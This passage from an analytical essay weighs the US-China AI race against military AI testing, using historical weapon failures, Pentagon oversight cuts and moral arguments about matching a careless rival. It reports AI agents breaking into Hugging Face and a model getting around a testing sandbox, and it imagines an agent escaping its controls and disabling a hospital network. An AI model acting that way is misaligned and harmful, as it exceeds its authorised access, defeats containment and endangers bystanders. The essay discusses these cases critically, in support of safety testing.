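The Bureau spent much of that time blaming the captains, and the Navy removed some of them from command. By June 1942 Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, worth about $128 million at Cox's price, with very little result. Admiral Charles Lockwood then had a submarine fire at a net, and the first torpedo, set to run at 10 feet, cut a hole at 25 feet (Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*). Hegseth hopes the military will learn quickly from field use, but the Navy had learned almost nothing from six months of it, because nobody could see why a shot had missed and the designers did not believe the crews.

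Japan tested its torpedoes on real target ships. It developed the long-range Type 93 from the early 1920s until 1935, and the torpedo later sank seven American cruisers and nine destroyers. So Japan's torpedoes were more thoroughly tested and also better. But Japan tested them in peacetime, when it could take an extra year without losing battles.

The Navy skimped on testing the Mark 14 torpedo to save money, not to beat Japan, so it is not an example of a race lowering standards. Every Mark 14 also ran too deep, so a dozen realistic shots would have revealed the problem, whereas an AI system may fail in one situation out of a thousand. But AI faults can hide one another, as the Mark 14's did. If operators quietly correct a system's mistakes, commanders may not learn about them until they let the system act alone.

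### Patriot batteries in 2003

On 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot took it for an enemy radar and fired a missile at it. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing the pilot.

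A British inquiry found that the Patriot's software had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery had no direct contact with its headquarters because its communications equipment had not arrived, and the crew had about a minute to decide. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that in the F/A-18 case, the system reported an incoming missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, they fired.

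The Patriot did its main job well. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and destroyed eight, and probably the ninth. Two of their eleven targets were friendly aircraft. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, so Patriots shot down about one flight in 20,000. If the Army had tested the Patriot beforehand on 1,000 ordinary flights, it would have had about a 5% chance of seeing the problem. It could have found the problem much sooner by flying an aircraft with a dead transponder toward a battery cut off from headquarters.

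The task force also wrote that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. As with the torpedo, there were warnings before anyone died. The equipment for telling friend from foe had performed poorly in many exercises, and nobody had fixed it.

The Tornado shootdown is better evidence about automation than about haste. The Army had used the Patriot since the 1980s, so nobody had rushed an untried system into battle. The Patriot also followed rules that engineers had written and could inspect after an accident, unlike modern AI, which learns from data. Still, the shootdown gives reason to doubt that a human operator will catch an AI system's mistakes. A human was in charge of the Patriot, but had a minute to decide and almost no information except what came from the machine.

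### Why AI is harder to test

Unlike a torpedo, an AI model that has passed its tests may behave differently a month later, after an update. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 the same questions and found that accuracy at telling whether a number was prime had fallen from 84% to 51%. Those versions are long out of date, but developers still cannot predict everything that an update will change, so each update makes earlier test results less reliable.

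Showing that a system rarely fails takes many trials. If a system fails with probability *p*, its chance of passing *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the military adopts a new model every month, testers must either repeat the trials every month or show why the old results still apply.

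Conditions in the field also differ from those in training. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that searched images for missiles. When it was given images from a new angle, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, though its own accuracy estimate was about 90%. An enemy will also look for such weaknesses. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre describes how engineers spent six days training a robot to detect approaching Marines, then challenged eight Marines to reach it unseen. The robot detected none of them, including two who somersaulted, two who hid under a cardboard box and one who dressed as a fir tree.

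Finally, testers also have to examine the people who use the system. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much. Experience with a good system can increase this overreliance, because operators who have seen it answer correctly many times have less reason to check its next answer.

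### What faster testing needs

Not every test has to take years. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers while still planning a purchase, test in repeated short rounds, regularly ask users for feedback, and make more use of digital twins, which are detailed computer models of real systems. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

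Simulation speeds up testing the most. At ten live trials a day, 3,000 trials take 300 days. If a simulated trial takes a minute, one simulator can run 3,000 in 50 hours, well within Hegseth's 30 days. But somebody has to build the simulator before the model arrives, and it contains only the conditions its designers thought of. The Navy's torpedo exercises were also simulations, and they left out the explosion. Testers therefore need some live trials to check the simulator, and a steady supply of new cases from the field, especially failures.

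A commander can also field a system in stages. Soldiers might first use a new targeting model only to suggest where analysts should look, while the previous version stays available in case the new one does worse. If it does well, they can rely on it for more. This provides much of what Hegseth wants from field use, as long as soldiers can report failures without being blamed the way the torpedo captains were, and the people who judge those reports did not design the system.

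The Pentagon tried another shortcut in a counter-drone memo in autumn 2026. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth reissued the memo in November as a "corrected copy". According to the Pentagon's summary, reproduced in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must reuse existing test data for comparable decisions and may give temporary approval if tests show that the risk is low or manageable. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same weapon unless a material change creates a new risk. This restriction is sensible for a gun or a jammer, but whether it is sensible for a weapon that runs on AI depends largely on whether officials count a model update as a material change.

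### What the Pentagon did in 2026

On June 5 President Trump signed a broader order on AI in defence and intelligence, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Agencies must make sure all the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". "Reliable" means a system performs as required without failure under given conditions, and "controllable" means people can monitor and correct it. Trump also required testing, called for an AI test range, and gave officials 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard test methods.

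Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, reads Trump's memo as making assurance "a term of the contract" (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). That goes slightly beyond the text. The memo makes agencies responsible for ensuring reliability, and the only contract clause it specifies bars companies from disabling or altering a system without the government's approval. But agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, so a company that kept supplying unreliable systems could lose its business. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change from Biden's policy, but asks whether anyone trusts this White House to carry it out.

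Trump also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The existing version requires testing and a way for humans to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Senator Gallego's office warned against any revision that shortened testing.

As these duties grew, the Pentagon cut the staff who could check them. Congress created an independent testing office in 1983, after scandals that included M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to it, saying a review had found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons (Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025). In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the cuts might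 weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety.

The unit-by-unit figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts at the Pentagon's testing office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a GAO count of 126 before the cuts. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Warren's letter also says that the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on a faster purchasing route, and that by August the Pentagon had carried out none of GAO's 13 recommendations on testing.

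The office that promotes responsible AI was also understaffed, with three of its ten posts filled in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). GAO's report on AI in the Pentagon explains that the Pentagon set up its responsible AI programme partly to speed adoption, on the theory that soldiers use what they trust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same as "operationally effective AI".

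GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor it after deployment (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so these answers may improve, but a military that relies on learning from field use has to monitor its systems there.

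The Pentagon has kept its checks on AI-written code. Under a software rule that took effect in September, developers must treat such code as unverified and test it about as rigorously as code that people write, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. But a Senate bill would make weapons testing less independent. It would create a command for robotic and autonomous weapons and give it authority over operational testing (National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*), so the people who wanted a weapon would also judge whether it worked, much as the Bureau of Ordnance did.

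Policy in late 2026 therefore requires testing but treats independent checks of it as an obstacle. Hegseth could defend the smaller office if the services tested well without it, and some may. But the Pentagon now has fewer people to check whether they do, and a 30-day deadline gives those people less time.

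## Whether a lead is worth the risk of holding it

Premise 4 is that falling behind is worse than the added risk. In the inequality *T* × *V* > *B*, this premise concerns *V*, the harm from each lost month of lead. Hegseth applies it to weapons in general, while other supporters apply it to an AI system so capable that whoever builds it first could dictate terms to everyone else.

### What supporters hope to win

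Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the best-known version of this case in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He argued that superintelligence differs from hypersonic missiles or stealth aircraft because it would give the leading country a "decisive military advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's broader term is "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that its holder could dominate the world even if all its rivals combined against it. Rivals facing an ordinary lead can still resist and catch up. America has long led China in jet engines, for example, and China has remained independent.

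Katzke and Futerman give two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The leader's abilities must jump too quickly for rivals to keep pace or interfere. The new system must also be able to stop a nuclear power from retaliating, or that power can still deter the leader.

Supporters also fear what a dictatorship would do with such a lead. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies must stay ahead because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, call this fear reasonable. Dictators have always needed obedient soldiers and police. A coup in Moscow failed in August 1991 partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. A government whose AI systems did the work of its soldiers would not have to worry about such refusals. If that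 government also dominated the world, no foreign power could help its subjects, and its rule might last for centuries.

### How far ahead America is

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in May 2026 and put it about eight months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open-weight Chinese models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The technology executive Graylin gives the lowest estimate, two to three months, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

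Analysts disagree about the lead partly because they measure it differently. Developers release models only every few weeks or months, and two models rarely get the same score. An analyst therefore has to compare a Chinese model with the American model scoring just above it, the one scoring just below it, or a smooth curve through all the American models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers the curve. All three methods miss unreleased models, so the lead inside the laboratories may be longer.

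The gap looks smaller as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index declared it "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, according to Business Today (2026). The comparison uses scores from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers (Fortune, 2026). If the leader's score was around 1,500, 2.7% is about 40 points, and voters would prefer its answer about 56% of the time. That is a small difference in everyday conversation, but it is weak evidence of how the models compare on harder work. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models at cyberattacks, a week after its release impressed Silicon Valley.

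The gap also changes quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November, the best American model scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese model scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the likely gap at up to nine months. It attributed the gap to tighter rules on renting chips abroad and better defences against distillation, though the index had also changed its method.

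In the same month, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee warned that Chinese models were no longer reliably six months behind in critical areas such as cybersecurity. Their main example was a Chinese open-weight model that, according to an American developer, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous to release. The example is worrying because anyone can download the Chinese model, even though a five-month gap is only slightly shorter than a six-month one.

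America's lead in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts by owner instead of location, and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. That share leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch's middle estimate is that smuggled chips make up a third of China's total. Including them would raise the Chinese share to about 8%.

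China will find it hard to close this gap by itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

### Whether a lead lasts

A country with at least seven times its rival's computing power is only about seven months ahead in models. Arbel and Tokson's explanation is that knowledge about AI leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasoned at length before answering. The company revealed little about how it had trained o1, but competitors now knew that the approach worked and put their effort into it. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach successfully. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up often speeds up its rivals too.

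They also object that an AI race has no finish line, whereas the first country to land people on the Moon won the space race. An AI developer that gets ahead has to stay ahead of rivals who copy its results. They argue that a country could win for good only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. If politicians mean one of those things by "winning", they should tell voters.

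Arbel and Tokson grant that a few countries have kept technological leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Both technologies depend on huge investment and on skills that engineers learn in the factory and cannot easily write down. Arbel and Tokson think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, online access to models and researchers who change employers.

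That is true of methods but much less true of computing power, which depends on the machines they name as an exception. So American methods leak within months, but the American lead in computing power may last for years. Governments and companies can also slow the leaks, if Tom's Hardware is right about why the gap grew in the autumn.

Leaks also make being behind less of a disadvantage. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1, and Graylin notes that the American company Cursor built a coding model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If China took the lead, American developers could learn from Chinese models in the same way, at least while Chinese companies kept publishing them. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

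Colin Kahl, who ran Pentagon policy under Biden, doubts there is a single lead to win. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (QOSHE, 2026), a Foreign Affairs essay, he describes separate contests over frontier models, computing power, the standards other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. America could win some and China others. He expects an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with American companies ahead in advanced services and Chinese companies spreading cheaper technology around the world.

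Kahl's view makes it less likely that losing a few months in frontier models would decide everything. But in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that some Americans draw the opposite lesson, that China is so strong elsewhere that America can't risk losing its edge in models. Qian replies that China's supposed strengths would matter little during a slowdown. For instance, China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but cannot turn it into computing power without advanced chips. Weighing a lead against a risk also requires accepting that some lead would be long enough, yet when Qian asked people in Washington how long a lead America would need before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer.

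For a lead to matter, the new models also have to reach the people who would use them. Graylin writes that the American military can take more than 12 months to approve a new model for classified work, and cites reports that officers planned recent operations in Iran with a 20-month-old model. Delays that long would use up the whole lead before any soldier benefited. Hegseth's 30-day deadline is meant to shorten these delays, and the lead will be worth more if it succeeds.

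Companies that lead in AI clearly earn more from it. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. But customers can switch easily, and Arbel and Tokson see few network effects like those that keep people on a social network because their friends are there. American companies already use Chinese models because they are cheap. A country that lost its lead in models would lose revenue, but it could win much of it back with a better model.

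### What recursive self-improvement would change

Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to think that a short lead could become decisive. South China Morning Post (2026) describes the common belief that whoever achieves it first would have an unassailable lead.

Suppose China is seven months behind, and AI makes research five times as fast once a developer reaches a certain level. During the seven months before China reaches that level, America makes as much progress as it would have made in 35 months at the old speed. That is roughly the gap between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and the best models of February 2026. When China gets the same speed-up, the gap stops growing, and China again reaches each new level seven months after America.

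A short lead in time can become a very large lead in ability, but only until the rival starts its own speed-up. If progress then stalls, the rival catches up within seven months. Arbel and Tokson expect something like this stall, because returns to research usually diminish and because chips, factories and electricity would limit even a very clever AI.

Those limits may help America, though. Suppose China's chip shortage limits it to a twofold speed-up. A year after that speed-up begins, China would be 14 months behind instead of seven. Self-improvement extends a lead most when the leader also has more of whatever limits progress, and America has far more chips.

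The first stage of this process has already begun. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that it was handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which made its work faster. It added that no system could yet design and build its successor alone, and that this might never happen. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology said that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train", and Scientific American noted that Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public. But people inside the companies are worried too. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the American government to prepare to pace automated AI research, according to the Institute for Progress.

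If self-improvement were already giving America a lead that China could not close, Chinese models should be falling further behind. The gap grew in the autumn of 2026, but at nine months it is well within the range seen since 2023, and the rules on chips and the defences against distillation may explain the growth. The evidence so far fits faster progress on both sides better than a runaway leader, but it does not rule one out. The effect of self-improvement would be small at first and might appear inside a laboratory before it appeared in public rankings.

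Even a runaway leader would have to use its advantage before the rival caught up. America was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948. America had only about 50 bombs then, and its leaders did not want another world war. A country with a few months of AI superiority would face a rival with hundreds of nuclear warheads. Some analysts fear that AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence nearly perfect. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI could attack. Nobody can settle this in advance, so a decisive advantage remains possible, but it requires much more than a seven-month lead.

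### Winning with a system that nobody controls

A lead benefits a country only if the country's own system obeys it. In July 2026 OpenAI was one of the world's two leading developers, but that did not stop its agents from breaking into Hugging Face. With a more powerful system, the harm from losing control could far exceed the benefit of winning the race. If losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, a country with less than a two-thirds chance of keeping control would be better off if nobody built such a system.

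Supporters of premise 4 answer that somebody will build such a system anyway, and that a Chinese one might escape control too. Like Bessent's argument, this is a reason to stay in the race, but it justifies skipping safety measures only if rushing has little effect on the chance of keeping the system under control.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if a lead in AI would bring a decisive military advantage, it is hard to maintain that the lead is worth the risk. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they point out that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be the worst kind of system to lose control of. Such an advantage also requires very fast progress, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling each new system. If progress became five times faster, then by the time a safety team had studied a model for three months, the newest models would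 be ahead of that model by what used to be 15 months of progress, and the team's methods might no longer work on them.

Winning the race could also damage the American institutions it was meant to protect. Katzke and Futerman note that whoever controlled such a system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming power over other Americans as over foreigners, and could carry out a coup much more easily. An American victory would still be better than a Chinese one if American institutions survived it, but people who defend premise 4 usually just assume they would.

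### Why a rival might strike first

A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to attack before that happens. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei hoped that democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so a Chinese official could read the phrase as a plan to end Communist rule in China. Beijing might try to disable American data centers with cyberattacks or missiles, hoping the war would stay limited.

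Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to race without a serious risk of war. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and America would have little reason to. America might hide its progress, but that would be difficult with enormous data centers and thousands of employees. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be close, and America would have no spare time for safety. Security is also a problem, because if Chinese spies can steal the American system, the lead disappears, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

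Governments have attacked weapons programmes before. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. American officials studied an attack on China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, but in September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. China tested its first bomb a month later. America held back even when China had no nuclear weapons, so a Chinese attack on a nuclear-armed America seems unlikely.

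Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a country would attack to stop a rival's AI research. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not stop the research. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would become much more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, so an AI race could also make a war there more likely.

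The danger of an attack comes more from the speed and purpose of the leader's programme than from weak safeguards. Even a careful American project could provoke China if Beijing believed it was about to succeed. The danger is therefore a stronger argument against racing for dominance than against skipping any particular test. But a measure that slows a project or opens it to inspection both lowers the risk of an accident and gives the rival less reason to panic.

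### How large the prize has to be

Whether premise 4 justifies dropping a safety measure depends on how likely the delay is to change who finishes first. Suppose America is equally likely to be anywhere from six months behind to 14 months ahead at the crucial moment. Each month of delay then lowers its chance of finishing first by five percentage points. A measure is worth its delay if the reduction in the risk of disaster, multiplied by the harm a disaster would do, is greater than the reduction in the chance of finishing first, multiplied by the value of finishing first.

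| Delay | Fall in the chance of finishing first | Risk reduction needed if finishing first is worth 2% of a disaster | Risk reduction needed if it is worth 50% of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 1.3 points | 0.03 points | 0.7 points |
| 6 weeks | 6.9 points | 0.14 points | 3.5 points |
| 1 year | 60 points | 1.2 points | 30 points |

If AI offers only an ordinary lead, worth 2% as much as avoiding a disaster, even a year's delay is worthwhile for a modest gain in safety. If the lead is decisive, a year's delay has to reduce the risk by 30 percentage points, and few people think the risk is that high. In that case, Premise 4 is a serious argument against slowing down alone for a year. It is a much weaker argument against a measure that takes 8 days, though that measure still has to reduce the risk somewhat. The table assumes that China does not slow down when America does. If China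 does slow down, the required reductions are smaller.

Premise 4 therefore holds only if the prize is large and lasting and the added risk is small, but forecasts rarely include both. If AI improves gradually, developers have time to find and fix its faults, but rivals also have time to catch up, and the prize is ordinary. If AI improves explosively, the prize may be decisive, but the leader has less time to make its system safe and its rival has more reason to attack. A politician who cites world dominance as the prize and a faulty chatbot as the risk is taking the prize from the explosive forecast and the risk from the gradual one.

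Katzke and Futerman show that the risk and the prize tend to rise together, but not which rises faster, so this doesn't prove that the risk is always greater. Someone could consistently believe in a decisive advantage and expect control to be easy. Aschenbrenner firmly believes in the decisive advantage but doesn't expect control to be easy, and he wants America to be far enough ahead to use part of its lead to work on alignment.

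## Whether a rival's conduct can justify one's own

If all four premises hold for some safety measure, dropping it would serve our interests. Whether dropping it would also be right depends on whose losses the calculation included. The worked example included payoffs only for the two racing states and left out people in Brazil or Portugal, whom a disaster would also hit.

### Explaining, excusing and justifying

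Imagine that a laboratory in California has finished a new AI agent and plans to spend three weeks testing whether it can escape its controls. A Chinese competitor announces that it will release its own agent on Monday. The Californian laboratory's director cancels the test. The agent escapes and shuts down a hospital network in Portugal, and patients die.

The competitor's announcement explains the director's decision. Investigators who want to prevent another accident need to know that she was afraid of losing customers, just as they would need to know that a speeding driver was late for work. But being late doesn't make it right to speed. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt similarly explain why sensible people might cut corners.

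An excuse reduces a person's blame for a decision that was still wrong. The director would have an excuse if officials had ordered her to release the agent that night and threatened her with prison. Much of the blame would then pass to the officials.

A justification shows that the decision was right despite the deaths. The director would have been justified if the competitor's agent had been about to knock out power grids in several countries and only her agent could have stopped it in time. Anyone else in her position should then have done the same.

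The argument for matching a rival that skips safety tests has to justify skipping them, not just excuse it, because the people who use the argument are recommending a policy. A government that decides in advance to skip the tests has time to consider the alternatives, so it cannot plan on being excused later.

### "They do it too"

When Chinese state media call American labs reckless, replying that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also got around a testing sandbox shows at most that the critics are hypocrites. OpenAI's agents still broke into Hugging Face, and the company's customers are no safer because a Chinese model also misbehaved.

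People who say "they do it too" often have a more reasonable complaint about fairness. If America pays for precautions and China does not, both are safer but only America has paid. The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this kind of unfairness in a 1975 paper, reprinted in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). If several people are pushing a car uphill and one stops, the others have a grievance because they have to push harder. Glover thinks nobody has this grievance against a non-voter, because one person's not voting doesn't make it harder for others to vote. *Making No Difference* (2021), a Pomona College lecture summary, objects that people who care about fairness would condemn a shirker even if nobody had to work harder.

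On either view, the grievance is against the country that fails to do its share. If China shirks, America may be entitled to demand more of it, but that doesn't give an American laboratory the right to put patients in Portugal at risk.

### "Someone will do it anyway"

Most of Glover's paper concerns a different defence. A scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons agrees that it would be better if nobody did such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. People defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. Glover points out that a hired killer or a gas chamber guard at Belsen could say this too. Few of us would accept this defence from them, but it is hard to refute if we judge actions only by their results.

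Glover first replies by looking at how the harm adds up. If a candidate wins an election by 1,000 votes, one fewer vote would not have changed the result. Harm can instead grow with each contribution. In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but all 100 lunches are gone again. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm, as much as before.

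Each laboratory that might lose control of its systems adds its own risk to the total, however careless the others are.

Skipping safeguards is less likely to add harm when one careless rival is enough to cause it, as may be the case when a terrorist wants help with a pathogen. But this holds only if the developer's model is no better than the one the terrorist already has. The best American models were far ahead of Kimi K3 in the July hacking tests, so a criminal who can already misuse Kimi K3 would gain a lot from an American model without safeguards. Politicians who say that America is far ahead therefore can't easily claim that safeguards on its models make no difference.

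Governments have often used the same defence for selling weapons. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, discusses a case from 2014, when Hong Kong's police used British-made tear gas against pro-democracy protesters. Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, called this "a rather immaterial point" because Hong Kong could have bought the gas from America. Christensen replies that a minister would first have to know whether other suppliers had enough gas at the right time, what they charged, and whether their governments would have allowed the sale. A buyer usually has a reason for choosing one supplier over another, so we should presume that a sale makes a difference until someone shows that it doesn't. In 2015 Britain licensed a company to sell Hong Kong unlimited quantities of tear gas and other riot-control equipment. The government did not know how much the company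 would sell under that licence, so it could hardly know that the sales would make no difference.

The Trump administration used the argument in 2019, when Congress voted to suspend arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. But the Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) found that buyers weigh many things before they change suppliers. An air force that flies American jets, for example, depends on American spare parts and training.

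Christensen also distinguishes sellers who would stop if their sales made a difference from sellers who would carry on regardless. The same distinction applies to AI developers. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have said they would support a pause if every competitor paused too, so their rivals' conduct matters to them. A developer that would drop its safeguards even if its rivals kept theirs has some other reason for doing so, and should defend that reason instead.

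Glover thinks a scientist who refuses a job in weapons research can do good even if someone else will take it. The scientist can do more useful research instead, and may make colleagues think less of weapons work. One refusal can also lead to others, just as one acceptance can. Glover calls this kind of process a spiral, as when people sell a currency and others lose confidence and sell too. He admits that these effects may be too small to matter if the scientist is obscure, poor and unlikely to find other work, but a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell might have great influence. America is more like Russell than like the obscure scientist, because Chinese developers and officials follow what it does.

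Some people would refuse to take part in something they think wrong, whatever the results. Glover names this attitude after the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies might rule the world, but not with his help. Glover admires people who live like this but doubts that they always choose rightly, since others may suffer because of their refusal. A government that kept every safeguard while a dictatorship took over the world would have to answer this criticism.

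### The lesser evil

The best moral case for matching a careless rival is that, although dropping safeguards endangers innocent people, the rival's victory would hurt them more. Pete Hegseth makes this kind of argument in his memo on military AI, where he weighs the risks of imperfect alignment against the risks of moving too slowly.

Philosophers have debated a similar argument about war. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer held that armies must not deliberately attack civilians except in what he called a supreme emergency. His main example was Britain's bombing of German cities. Bellamy (2022), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non combatants in war*, explains that Walzer allowed the exception only if the danger was imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind", and no other means would do. *Even Dirtier Hands in War* adds that the state must be the victim of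 aggression.

| Condition | Britain in 1940, as Walzer described it | America's AI race with China |
|---|---|---|
| The state is a victim of aggression | Germany was waging a war of conquest | China has not attacked |
| Defeat is imminent | France had fallen and Britain seemed to stand alone | American models are about seven months ahead |
| Defeat would be catastrophic | Nazi rule meant massacre and enslavement | Possible, if AI gave a dictatorship lasting control over other countries |
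| Nothing else would prevent defeat | Bombers were the only weapon that could reach Germany | America could also tighten chip controls or protect its models from theft |

The matching argument might meet the third condition, but at present it doesn't meet the others. If China were a few weeks from a system that could disarm every other country, defeat would be imminent. Even then, a supporter would have to show that skipping a particular test would let America build such a system first, and that no safer option would.

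Supporters can fairly object that these conditions are too strict, because Walzer was asking when a state may kill civilians on purpose, whereas a developer that skips a test only raises the chance of an accident. We allow ambulance drivers to run red lights, but we expect them to slow down at the crossing. Walzer also wrote that "simply not to intend the death of civilians is too easy", and that soldiers must accept some risk to themselves to spare civilians. By the same reasoning, a country should give up some of its lead to avoid endangering bystanders.

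Bellamy rejects Walzer's exception, partly because he thinks leaders rarely face a straight choice between breaking the rules and being destroyed. British air commanders had favoured bombing industrial cities since the First World War. When the crisis came, they offered politicians no other plan, though Britain had other ways to defend itself. In 2018, before anyone spoke of an emergency, Mark Zuckerberg was already citing China as a reason not to regulate. If people recommend the same policy whether or not there is an emergency, the emergency is probably not their main reason for it.

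Bellamy also worries that anyone can claim the exception. Serbs in the 1990s could have said that defeat in Bosnia would mean massacre and expulsion, and used this to justify what their forces did to Bosnians. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Jeremy Waldron considers whether a country's enemies could invoke the exception. A Chinese official who reads that America seeks global dominance could sincerely conclude that China faces a supreme emergency. If each country reasons this way about the other, both become careless.

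Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer on the ground that the exception is "tightly cabined". The exception is also temporary. Walzer thought Britain's permission to bomb cities had lapsed by 1942, once America and the Soviet Union were in the war and Germany had suffered its first defeats. Politicians who cite China as a reason to oppose safety rules rarely say how large a lead would be enough to bring the rules back.

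### People who agreed to neither gamble

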